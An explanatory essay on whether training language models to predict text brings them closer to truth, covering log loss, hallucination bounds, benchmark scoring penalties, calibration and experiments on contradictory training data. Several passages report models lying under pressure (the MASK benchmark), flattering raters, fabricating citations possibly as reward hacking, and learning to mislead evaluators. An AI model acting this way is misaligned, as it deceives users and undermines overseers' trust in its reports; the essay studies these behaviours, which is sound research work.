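# Predictive accuracy and truth-seeking in learned models

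## Prediction, truth and the three questions they raise

A language model is a computer program that takes text and estimates what comes next. The systems behind today's chat assistants and coding agents were all first trained to do this, and most of their knowledge comes from that training. The training text contains true statements, sincere errors, lies and fiction, mostly without labels. Whether getting better at predicting such text also brings a model closer to the truth depends largely on what "closer to the truth" means. A system can output true sentences without having any view of the world, or have an accurate picture of the world that never shows in its output.

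### From text predictor to assistant

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. For example, after "so long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "of" almost zero. In practice, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens mostly match whole words in English, but the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy comes to 27 tokens. To generate any text, whether an answer, a poem or a computer program, software picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

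Training resembles a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon devised around 1950. A player guesses a hidden passage letter by letter, and hears the right letter after each wrong guess. In pretraining, a neural network (a large mesh of simple computing units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights) predicts tokens in a similar way. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. The adjustment is driven by a penalty called log loss, which grows as the probability of the actual token shrinks. The procedure measures only how well the network predicts the text and doesn't check whether the text is true.

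*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six openly released models. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, then trained with the same objective on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Roughly 10 trillion of the team's pretraining tokens were synthetic, produced by its own data pipelines, so much of what a modern model learns to predict is not raw human writing.

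Pretraining produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model continues a user's text rather than answering it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work on OpenAI's GPT models, in which the prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences and the output was "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." The output is useless as a reply but quite good as a guess about the document, because such a sentence could easily appear in a list of similar exercises. A base model can produce answers when the preceding text makes them likely. When the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* is followed by "A:", "Charles" is a strong candidate for the next word because the web is full of question lists in this format.

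Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn this predictor into an assistant. They usually begin with instruction tuning, which still trains the model to predict tokens, but on example instructions with good responses, and scores only its predictions of the response. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two candidate responses, and training makes the preferred one more probable. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as a maths problem whose answer a program can test. For its largest model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist models in fields such as search and scientific reasoning, merged them into one network, and finished by training it on another round of demonstrations.

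Truth partly enters here, since a maths checker rewards correct sums. But one of the preference pairs in Jurafsky and Martin concerns whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the winning response falsely claims that Americans call all processed foods in bottles "smoothies". It won because somebody preferred it to the alternative, which was just "Yes". Another of their examples, from a set of checkable tasks, asks whether the moon landing was government propaganda. The checker tests only whether the response contains one of three set phrases, so "My answer is yes" passes.

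### Accuracy about text, accuracy about the world

Suppose a corpus, or collection of training text, contains only two documents. In one, Aristotle teaches that the Sun circles the Earth. The other is a modern textbook, which explains that the Earth circles the Sun.

Now let a model predict both documents perfectly. Partway through Aristotle, where the next word names the body that moves, the model has to put its probability on "Sun". At the matching place in the textbook it has to put it on "Earth". A model that forecast "Earth" in both places, because the Earth is in fact what moves, would score worse, and training would push it out of the habit. Perfect predictive accuracy on this corpus therefore requires reproducing a false statement as faithfully as a true one. (One network continues both authors, which is why some researchers describe such models as simulators of many speakers.)

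If the prompt gives no hint of which document it belongs to, and the collection has one copy of each, the best forecast is an even split. Adding nine more copies of Aristotle raises the best forecast for "Sun" to ten in eleven, although nothing in the solar system has changed. The probability correctly estimates how often each word follows the prompt in this collection, but it does not estimate what moves.

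The two kinds of accuracy are still related. Jurafsky and Martin give a few unfinished sentences to show what a model can learn from prediction. In "The square root of 4 is", the likely continuation is also the true one, and a model that gets it right has learned some arithmetic. The likely continuation of "The professor said that" may be "he", which the model learns from the habits of writers. Training rewards both predictions in the same way.

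Removing lies from the corpus would not help either, because people also write false things that they believe. Aristotle's sincere claim that the Sun goes round the Earth, for example, would remain. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), a theoretical study of what word statistics reveal about meaning, notes in a footnote that its idealised truthful speakers produce only sentences they believe, which need not be true.

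### Truthful, honest, truth-tracking, truth-seeking

The terminology in this area is inconsistent. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) finds no consensus on what it means for an AI model to be honest. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state "what they believe and what is factually accurate". This definition doesn't settle whether Aristotle was honest when he stated something he believed but that was false.

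Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, keep these apart, and their definitions are short enough to write as logic. For every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

Put honesty and freedom from delusion together and truthfulness follows. The reverse does not hold. A car dealer who thinks a car is faulty, swears that it is sound, and happens to be mistaken about the fault has made a truthful statement dishonestly. Aristotle is the opposite case, an honest speaker whose statement is false. (A system that believes nothing and states nothing passes all three tests, so they are worth little unless the system also has to be informative.)

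Being truth-tracking is close to being undeluded, but it concerns how internal states behave when the facts change. A system tracks the truth about some matter if it has internal states that vary with the facts, whatever it uses those states for. A stopped clock is right twice a day, but it doesn't track the time because its hands don't move as the time changes. A system can also track the truth without stating it. Suppose a forecaster in a town full of Aristotelians has worked out that the Earth moves, but her job is to predict what her neighbours will say moves. She reports "the Sun". This is a sincere and correct forecast of their opinion, though it would be a lie if she gave it as her own answer. A base model's probabilities are always forecasts of what comes next in a text, so a reader who takes the resulting sentence as an answer about what moves is mistaking a prediction about text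 for a claim about astronomy.

A system seeks truth when it gathers evidence and revises its views to bring them closer to the truth. A thermometer does not do this, even though it tracks the temperature. An astronomer may do it for years and still be wrong. For example, she might spend a year measuring the stars for the small shift they should show if the Earth moves. If her instruments are too coarse to detect the shift, she will responsibly but wrongly conclude that the Earth stands still.

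"Honest" is the hardest of these four words to apply to a machine, because it presupposes that something in the machine counts as a belief, and philosophers disagree about what would. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), honesty has an operational definition only where researchers can determine what a model assesses to be true. They can then distinguish dishonesty (stating what it assesses as false) from incompetence (stating a falsehood it assesses as true). Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a public standard for much the same reason, since an inspector can check a statement against the world without settling what the machine believes. They also worry about rewarding honesty alone, because if training also rewards some false statement, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. And they point out that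 a company can deceive the public through a spokesperson who sincerely repeats what her colleagues know to be untrue. A system with many parts could deceive people in the same way.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Prediction leads to truth" can mean any of the following.

1. **Outputs are true.** As a model's predictions improve, more of the statements it produces are true. Given a plain question about which body moves, it outputs "the Earth".
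2. **Internal states track the truth.** As predictions improve, the network acquires states that vary with what is the case. Something inside it marks "the Earth moves" as true and "the Sun moves" as false, perhaps even while it is continuing Aristotle.
3. **The system aims at the truth.** Faced with the conflict between its two documents, it would look for further evidence and change its view accordingly.

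Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. A correct output may show only that the question read like the textbook, and the same network might have given the other answer just as fluently if the question had read like Aristotle. A network could have an internal record of what is true because the record helps it predict textbook authors, and it could keep that record indefinitely without ever seeking anything out. A false output also does not show that the record is missing, as the example of the forecaster among the Aristotelians shows.

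Accuracy can also be confused with honesty, and Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They gave each model a prompt that supplied a reason to misstate a fact, then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms. They treated a consistent answer as the model's belief and counted a lie whenever the earlier statement contradicted that belief. Across 27 models, those with more training compute had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and were, if anything, less honest (a rank correlation of −0.60). Lie rates ranged from about 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

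In this sample, more accurate models tended to score lower on honesty, so accuracy would have been a misleading proxy for honesty. These models are all old now, and the correlations may well differ in current ones. Ren and colleagues attribute higher honesty scores largely to design choices and fine-tuning. They also infer a model's "belief" from a pattern in its answers, so the experiment compares outputs with other outputs and doesn't test internal tracking.

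### Who needs which claim

The claim about outputs matters most to the many people who use language models as a source of knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin list tutoring, question answering and help with scientific literature among the models' applications. A student who wants to know which body moves needs an answer that is right and stays right when she rephrases the question, whether or not the model has any aims.

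In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to build a system that gives accurate probabilities for statements about the world, including whether a proposed action would cause harm, without being an agent that chooses its answers for their effects. They do not expect ordinary text prediction to produce such a system, because a model that imitates human writing may also pick up human drives. They would therefore rewrite the corpus before training. For example, "Aristotle wrote that the Sun circles the Earth" would be recorded as a true observation, while "The Sun circles the Earth" would become a separate statement of unknown truth. The predictor would have to assign that statement a probability as one possible explanation of why Aristotle wrote it.

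So far the rewriting step has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues also assume that factual explanations will win out over imitation where direct observations are scarce, an empirical premise they say still needs checking. They use "honest" in their own sense, to describe a predictor whose answers are calibrated and non-strategic, though it can still be wrong if its data or starting assumptions are bad. They want this predictor to be accurate and have no preference about what happens next. Any agency the larger system needs would be in separate code that people can inspect.

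## What training rewards

The formula for log loss, the penalty in pretraining, is short, and it determines what a perfect predictor does when the documents disagree.

### The cost of a forecast

If a model gives probability q to the token that comes next, its penalty is −ln q, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The penalty is 0.693 for a token forecast at 0.5, 4.605 for one at 0.01, and zero for one at 1. The penalty is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a token that then appears, so training discourages certainty about anything the documents contradict even occasionally.

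Training minimises the average of this penalty over the data, which researchers also call cross-entropy. Write p(x) for how often continuation x follows a given prompt, and q(x) for the probability the model gives it. The expected loss is

L(q) = Σ p(x) · (−ln q(x))

Adding and subtracting ln p(x) inside the sum splits it in two:

L(q) = Σ p(x) · (−ln p(x)) + Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The left-hand sum is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text itself is. It doesn't depend on the model's forecast q, so no forecast can reduce it. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q(x) equals p(x) for every continuation. (This follows from ln z ≤ z − 1, by setting z = q(x)/p(x) and averaging over the data.) The best possible predictor therefore assigns each continuation a probability equal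 to its frequency in the text.

Suppose 70% of the documents that answer some question give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong answer. A model that assigns these answers probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 has an average loss of 0.611 nats, which is the entropy and so the lowest possible loss. A model that assigns 0.99 to the right answer and 0.01 to the wrong one has an average loss of 0.7 × 0.010 + 0.3 × 4.605, or 1.389 nats. Its loss is more than twice as high even though it gives the right answer a higher probability, and training would push that probability back towards 0.70. In this sense the objective rewards a model for producing text that resembles what people actually write, and it rewards correctness only to the extent that people are correct.

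The model can achieve an average loss below 0.611 if it can tell the documents apart. Suppose half come from a source that is right 95% of the time and half from one that is right 45% of the time, so the overall rate is still 70%. A model that recognises the source can forecast 0.95 for the first half and 0.45 for the second, which lowers its average loss to 0.443, so training rewards it for recognising the source.

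Training also rewards having information about which answer is right, but only as one input to the forecast. Without any, a model can do no better than give each of the two answers a 50% probability.

| What the model can tell | Probability it gives the right answer | Average cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the source nor the right answer | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| The source only | 0.50 | 0.693 |
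| The right answer only | 0.70 | 0.611 |
| Both | 0.95 or 0.45 | 0.443 |

Knowing the right answer reduces the model's loss by 0.082 nats when the source is unknown and by 0.250 nats when the model can identify it. A model that recognises speakers well therefore gains more from learning the facts, because it can use them to predict both speakers who get them right and those who get them wrong.

If a user always takes the model's most probable answer, the model that cannot tell the sources apart is right every time, because it gives the right answer a probability of 0.70 and the wrong one 0.30. The model that can tell them apart is the better predictor, but it is wrong whenever the prompt resembles the less reliable source, because it then gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.55 and the right one 0.45. It has a lower log loss than the first model but makes less truthful statements. The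 numbers are invented, but the example refutes any general claim that lower log loss means truer output.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

Evans and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2021 about GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020. They distinguished two kinds of false answer. GPT-3 got sums wrong because it was poor at predicting arithmetic, and a larger model trained with more computing power would probably get them right. But it also answered that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that humans typically use 10% of their brains. When asked what we can infer about global warming from cold weather, it replied that global warming is a hoax. These answers are common in human writing, so a model that produces them may be predicting well. Evans and colleagues therefore expected falsehoods of this kind to persist in larger models, which predict better.

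The three answers come from TruthfulQA, a 2021 test by Lin, Hilton and Evans with hundreds of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Two other models of the period, GPT-J and UnifiedQA, made similar mistakes. A prompt asking for accurate answers made GPT-3 considerably more truthful, as one would expect if the prompt made the text look like it came from a more reliable source.

GPT-3 showed a different kind of imitation when it was asked where the nearest supermarket was. It gave the location as the corner of Main Street and Elm Street, which may well be true for some American readers but was false for the researchers, who were in Oxford.

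Evans and colleagues called their argument speculative and limited it to unmodified language modelling. Later assistants have been modified considerably. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. These results are compatible with the 2021 argument, since the improvement came from changing what training rewards. TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest because its questions have been public for five years, and a recent model may have been trained on both the questions and the answers.

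### Facts that appear only once

Removing every false sentence from the corpus would end this imitation, but the model would still produce falsehoods. In May 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination.

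Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it from examples and then spell words it has rarely seen. If the corpus never gives a person's birthday, however, the model can't infer it from the rest of the text, because birthdays follow no pattern. The best forecast then spreads the probability evenly over the calendar, and software that has to pick a date from it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

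Log loss penalizes a model for predicting "I don't know" in place of a fact the writer knew. Whoever writes a sentence about someone's birthday usually knows the date, so the text continues with a date. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 days has a loss of 5.90 nats. If it instead gives 0.99 to "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 0.01 over the calendar, its loss is 10.51 nats. Evans and colleagues had also noticed that people write "I don't know" when they themselves lack the knowledge, so a model that imitates them learns to write it in those places, which have little to do with the gaps in its own training.

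How often this happens depends on how many facts the corpus leaves out, which can be estimated from the corpus itself. Alan Turing found that the share of observations seen exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be something new. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthday appears there only once. Then about a fifth of further birthday statements, drawn in the same way, would concern people whose birthday isn't there at all. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing, and the model may well have memorised them.

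Their theorem makes this precise. Let sr be the share of training examples that contain a once-seen fact, E the smallest number of wrong answers any question has (364 for birthdays), N the number of training examples and δ the model's miscalibration, explained below. With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The correction terms can put the guaranteed minimum error rate noticeably below sr. With sr = 0.20 and perfect calibration, the minimum is about 15% at ten million examples and reaches 19% only at a billion. The lower bound cannot be raised much, because an algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the possible answers elsewhere is perfectly calibrated and errs at roughly the rate sr.

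The proof uses a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this sorting if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice this sorter's error rate on a test where half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The supplement to the 2026 *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* sets out the remaining step. Training cannot depend on answers missing from the training data, so we can treat the answers to unseen questions as if they were drawn at random after training ended. On those questions any sorter is wrong half the time on average, so the lower bound on the model's error rate there is about 100%.

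Calibration connects the result to log loss. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration, in which statements to which the model gives more than a threshold probability make up the same share of its output as of the data. The difference between the two shares is δ. If the shares differed, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so a well-trained base model should have a small δ. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large δ. The errors of a well-trained base model are therefore a consequence of good prediction from a limited sample.

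All this depends on the idealised assumptions that the training data contain no errors, that each fact has one wording, that examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that the correct answer to each question is random and unrelated to every other answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that dropping some of these, such as the clean data and the single wording, would tend to raise real error rates. Dropping the last assumption would tend to lower them, because many facts are partly predictable from others (a surname is some evidence of a birthplace), and the bound gives little information about those facts. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical study of an earlier form of the result, also distinguishes two of that result's implications. The first is that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all once enough is missing from its data, and the second is that it does so at a rate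 close to the missing share.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relation by controlling how often each fact appeared. They used 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, to train simple models that choose each item based only on the previous one. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50%. It stayed below that share because miscalibration also rose, which the theorem allows for. Hallucination also rose with the share of facts seen only once when they fine-tuned transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, on short biographies.

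They then deliberately made the models less calibrated. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made the models overconfident about those examples and cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. In this case, worse calibration made the output more truthful. The result also casts doubt on the common practice of removing all duplicates from training data, which increases the share of facts that appear once.

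Experiments with small models and artificial data cannot show how much of a commercial chatbot's error comes from this source, but the general pattern holds more widely. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built from invented concepts, it is well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their pretraining data. The paper also reports that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare ones.

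### Marks for guessing

A developer can train a base model further to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it declined to answer anything else. They argue that hallucinations survive post-training because of how the field scores its tests.

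Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess scores p points on average, so guessing beats leaving a blank whenever p is above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded this way and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale may still have ranked "I don't know" below a fairly good answer containing a fabrication.

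A forecaster minimises log loss by reporting the probabilities she actually holds, whereas a right-or-wrong mark counts only her answer. The difference shows in OpenAI's published measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

The remedy is to take points off for errors. Choose a confidence threshold t, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtract t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Answering then earns, on average,

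p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints it as 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should decline. With t = 0 the penalty vanishes, and the rule becomes the ordinary one that rewards every guess.

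Many human exams have used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt them and to state the threshold in each question. If the instructions omit the threshold, a model that guesses more and one that abstains more are each best under some penalty, so ranking one above the other means little.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which summarizes the research for a general audience, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns below apply the proposed penalties to the summary's figures, per 100 questions.

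| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that guesses almost every time comes out slightly ahead, despite making nearly three times as many errors as the more cautious one. Under either penalty, it falls far behind, and both models score below zero, which is worse than leaving the whole test blank. Even the more cautious model was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted. However, neither model was told about the penalties, and they might have declined to answer more often if they had been. Both models also date from 2025, and current ones may do considerably better.

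The weak point in the theory is the step from tests to training. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Developers choose the models and methods that score well on them, and Kalai and colleagues infer that this pressure favours guessing. The inference is reasonable, but the benchmark survey doesn't measure how strong the pressure is. The same arithmetic applies directly to training when developers use a right-or-wrong checker as the reward in reinforcement learning, as the K2 Team and others do for mathematics.

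### Whether a model can tell that it is guessing

Penalties for errors only help a model that has some indication of how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule (1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one) and notes that the rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of success.

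Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, think that no such knowledge is available. They argue that a transformer holds only statistical associations between tokens. On this view, a low probability indicates that a phrase has few precedents in the training text, not that the model is ignorant of a fact. Because the network must always produce a next token, it fills gaps with whatever fits the pattern, and they argue that no reward scheme can change this. They propose a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the system to abstain when the check fails. In their experiments, it stopped every false answer.

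Both sides of this dispute hold that base models will err where the data are thin. Kalai and colleagues' example of a system that never hallucinates is a database that answers the questions it contains and declines all others. A model that has to produce a next token can still abstain, because "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens like any other. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce that sequence, but they say it would do so by pattern, without understanding when it is appropriate.

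The evidence is mostly against that claim. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, predicted its errors very closely, with a correlation of −0.97 between confidence and error rate across groups of answers sorted by confidence. When the model could abstain but was given no threshold, it tended to answer if its confidence was above about 39%, which would be the right policy if a wrong answer lost 0.63 points. When the instructions stated a threshold, the model abstained more as the threshold rose, but it gave its own confidence too little weight. An extra 10 percentage points of confidence offset only about 6.6 percentage points of threshold.

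So at least one model has a usable signal of its own uncertainty and acts on it imperfectly. A training reward can use that signal, whatever it consists of and whether or not it counts as knowledge. The critics' oracle shows that an outside check works where a suitable database exists, but it doesn't show that incentives fail. The SimpleQA figures suggest that a developer can get a model to abstain on many questions it would otherwise answer wrongly, though the two models compared differ in more than their willingness to abstain.

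### Rewards from approval

No program can check the answers to most of what people ask, so the reward comes from human judgement. Developers often train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The assistant then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Evans and colleagues predicted that training on human judgements would produce truthful systems only if the judges reliably penalised falsehood. Careful judges working from clear criteria might do so, and might even train a system that qualifies its claims better than people do. Users clicking on headlines would not, because they see a claim's appeal at once but need time to check it. A company that trained a system only to attract clicks could get falsehoods optimised for that purpose, even if nobody there wanted them and the system barely represented what makes a statement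 false.

Ordinary raters seem to have at least two biases that affect training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters prefer responses that agree with them. Training on such preferences encourages flattery, which the literature calls sycophancy.

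Training for reward can also magnify a bias that prediction would only reproduce. Suppose a user says that the Sun circles the Earth, and 60% of raters prefer the reply that agrees with him. A model trained to predict the preferred reply would agree 60% of the time, but one trained purely to win approval would agree every time, because raters are more likely to prefer agreement. In practice the effect should be weaker, because developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its starting point.

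Human feedback has also made models more truthful in some respects, since it is one of the methods that reduced the misconceptions GPT-3 used to repeat. Raters can recognise a superstition about mirrors, but they are much less likely to look up a citation. An invented reference looks just as good as a real one to a rater who doesn't check. Naboulsi (2026) looked for harm from this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

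Naboulsi put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, taken from before and after the various stages of post-training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Explicitly asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the base models. Asking for a longer answer did not have the same effect. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the works existed. The model ranked the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

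These results could mean that rewards taught the models to fabricate, but they could also be a side effect of learning to follow instructions, since a model that follows an instruction to cite sources when it has none will make them up. To help separate incentive from inability, part of the study used some questions that had a real but obscure source and others that had none. A model that merely can't retrieve the source should behave the same way on both kinds of question, while a model rewarded for fabricating should not. Naboulsi preregistered the prediction that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest. The data didn't support that prediction, either with the original twelve versions or with three more added.

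Naboulsi's own verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The models were also fairly small by current standards, at 8 to 72 billion weights, and the language model that judged the citations sometimes failed to confirm works that exist. Naboulsi mentions a more direct result by Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained with human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators without anyone intending to teach them to. For citations, the decisive experiment would change only the reward during training.

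## How a predictor treats contradictory sources

An ideal predictor splits its forecast evenly between a right and a wrong answer that are equally common and otherwise indistinguishable. A real network has limited size and training, and it has to handle questions that were not in its data. Its forecast could therefore differ from 50%, and there is an argument that it would favor the right answer.

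### Truth as the shorter file

The argument treats prediction as compression. Any predictor can compress text by giving likely text short codes and unlikely text long ones. A character predicted with probability q takes about −log₂ q bits, so a model with lower log loss produces a shorter file. Correct solutions to algebra problems follow from one small set of rules, and a network that has learned the rules can encode thousands of solutions in few bits. Careless slips follow no rule, so each one takes extra bits. A network trained to use fewer bits might therefore favor correct solutions. But a wrong rule that somebody applies every time also takes few bits to encode, so the argument gives no reason to expect the network to favor correct solutions over consistent errors.

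Krestnikov (2026) tested both halves of the argument in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, a single-author preprint retitled *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* in its revised version. Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. In the main set-up, each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing marked which was correct.

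In one corpus the errors were random. A solution that simplifies 3(2x + 5) − 4x might correctly reach 6x + 15 − 4x and then give 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another they were consistent, so every wrong solution to a given type of problem broke the same rule. For example, expanding a(b + c) as ab + c gives 2x + 5 for the same problem.

### One right answer against many wrong ones

Krestnikov first scored each model by how often it assigned a higher probability to the correct solution of a test problem than to a paired wrong solution. The first version of the preprint reported 83.1% for random errors and roughly half for consistent ones, which looked like strong support for the compression argument.

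Because random errors take many forms, the test can show a preference for truth in a model that has none. Suppose half the answers in the data are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong answers. A model that simply copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05, so the right answer is ten times as probable as the wrong one in every pair. If there is only one wrong answer, the same model gives each side 0.5 and the test shows a tie. Copying frequencies is therefore enough to produce the contrast expected from the compression argument.

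The revised version lists every error that the problem generator could have produced and adds up their probabilities:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(error 1) + … + P(error n))

A model that copies frequencies now scores 50%, no matter how many forms the errors take. For models with 86 million parameters, the right answer's share against random errors was 59.0%. The same models had a pair accuracy of 87.4%, so the pairwise test had overstated the excess over 50% about fourfold. With a second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once with either a right or a wrong solution, the share was 59.4%.

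Against one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four smaller model sizes. It seems to have fallen below half partly because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and every extra character lowers a solution's probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

Models smaller than 86 million parameters scored below 50% against random errors on the main corpus, down to 18.6% at 3.5 million. This is probably due more to weak arithmetic than to a preference for errors, because a model that can't do the arithmetic spreads its probability over many wrong strings. On a similar test, where a perfect model would score 100%, a 3.5-million-parameter model trained only on correct solutions scored 64.1%, and the 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%.

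The share also leaves out any probability the model gives to strings that are neither the right answer nor a listed error. A model that gave 0.50 to the right answer, 0.35 to the listed errors and 0.15 to other strings would score about 59% while copying the frequency of the right answer exactly. So a share of 59.0% does not show that the model gives more than half of its total probability to the right answer.

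A network with no bias towards truth can still output the right answer more often simply because the errors in its training texts disagree with one another. Suppose 30% of texts give the right answer and ten different errors appear in 7% each. Software that always picks the most probable answer will be right, even though most of the texts are wrong. In tests where the software picked the most probable character at each step, Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of problems when trained with random errors and 35.5% when trained with a consistent false rule.

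### Errors that the model can predict

In tests on larger models, Krestnikov varied how the wrong answers were generated but scored them against the same set of possible errors. Each wrong answer was the right one plus a number from a fixed list of ten. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of the ten to add, so a model could learn to predict the error. The table shows the right answer's share among solutions of equal length. The neutral value is 50%, or at most 51.3% after a small correction.

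| Wrong answers in the training data | 474 million parameters | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Ten possible errors, predictable from one digit | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

When the choice of error depended on two or three digits, the pattern was harder to learn, and the share at 474 million parameters returned to about 49%. When the choice depended on every number in the problem, no model learned the pattern, and the share was 54.8%, about the same as for random errors.

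The right answer lost its advantage when the errors became predictable. That makes sense under log loss, because a falsehood that follows from the text of the problem is as easy to predict as a truth. At 474 million parameters, the right answer still held 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the error that the pattern selected, so it would be too strong to say that the models came to favour the false system. The averages imply that roughly 43% of the probability was on the right answer, 24% on the selected error and a third on the other possible errors. A model that was merely less certain of its arithmetic could produce the same figures. Krestnikov leaves both explanations open, partly because the corpora with random and predictable errors did not contain the same problems.

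Frequency had a much clearer effect. When 40% of the solutions were correct and 60% followed one consistent false rule, the smallest models gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 20% were correct and 80% followed the false rule, they did so in 90% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because there is only one false form. These percentages are shares of pairs, not the probabilities the models gave the false solution. A model that reproduced the 40/60 split exactly would give the false solution a probability of 0.6 on every problem, and so would favour it in every pair.

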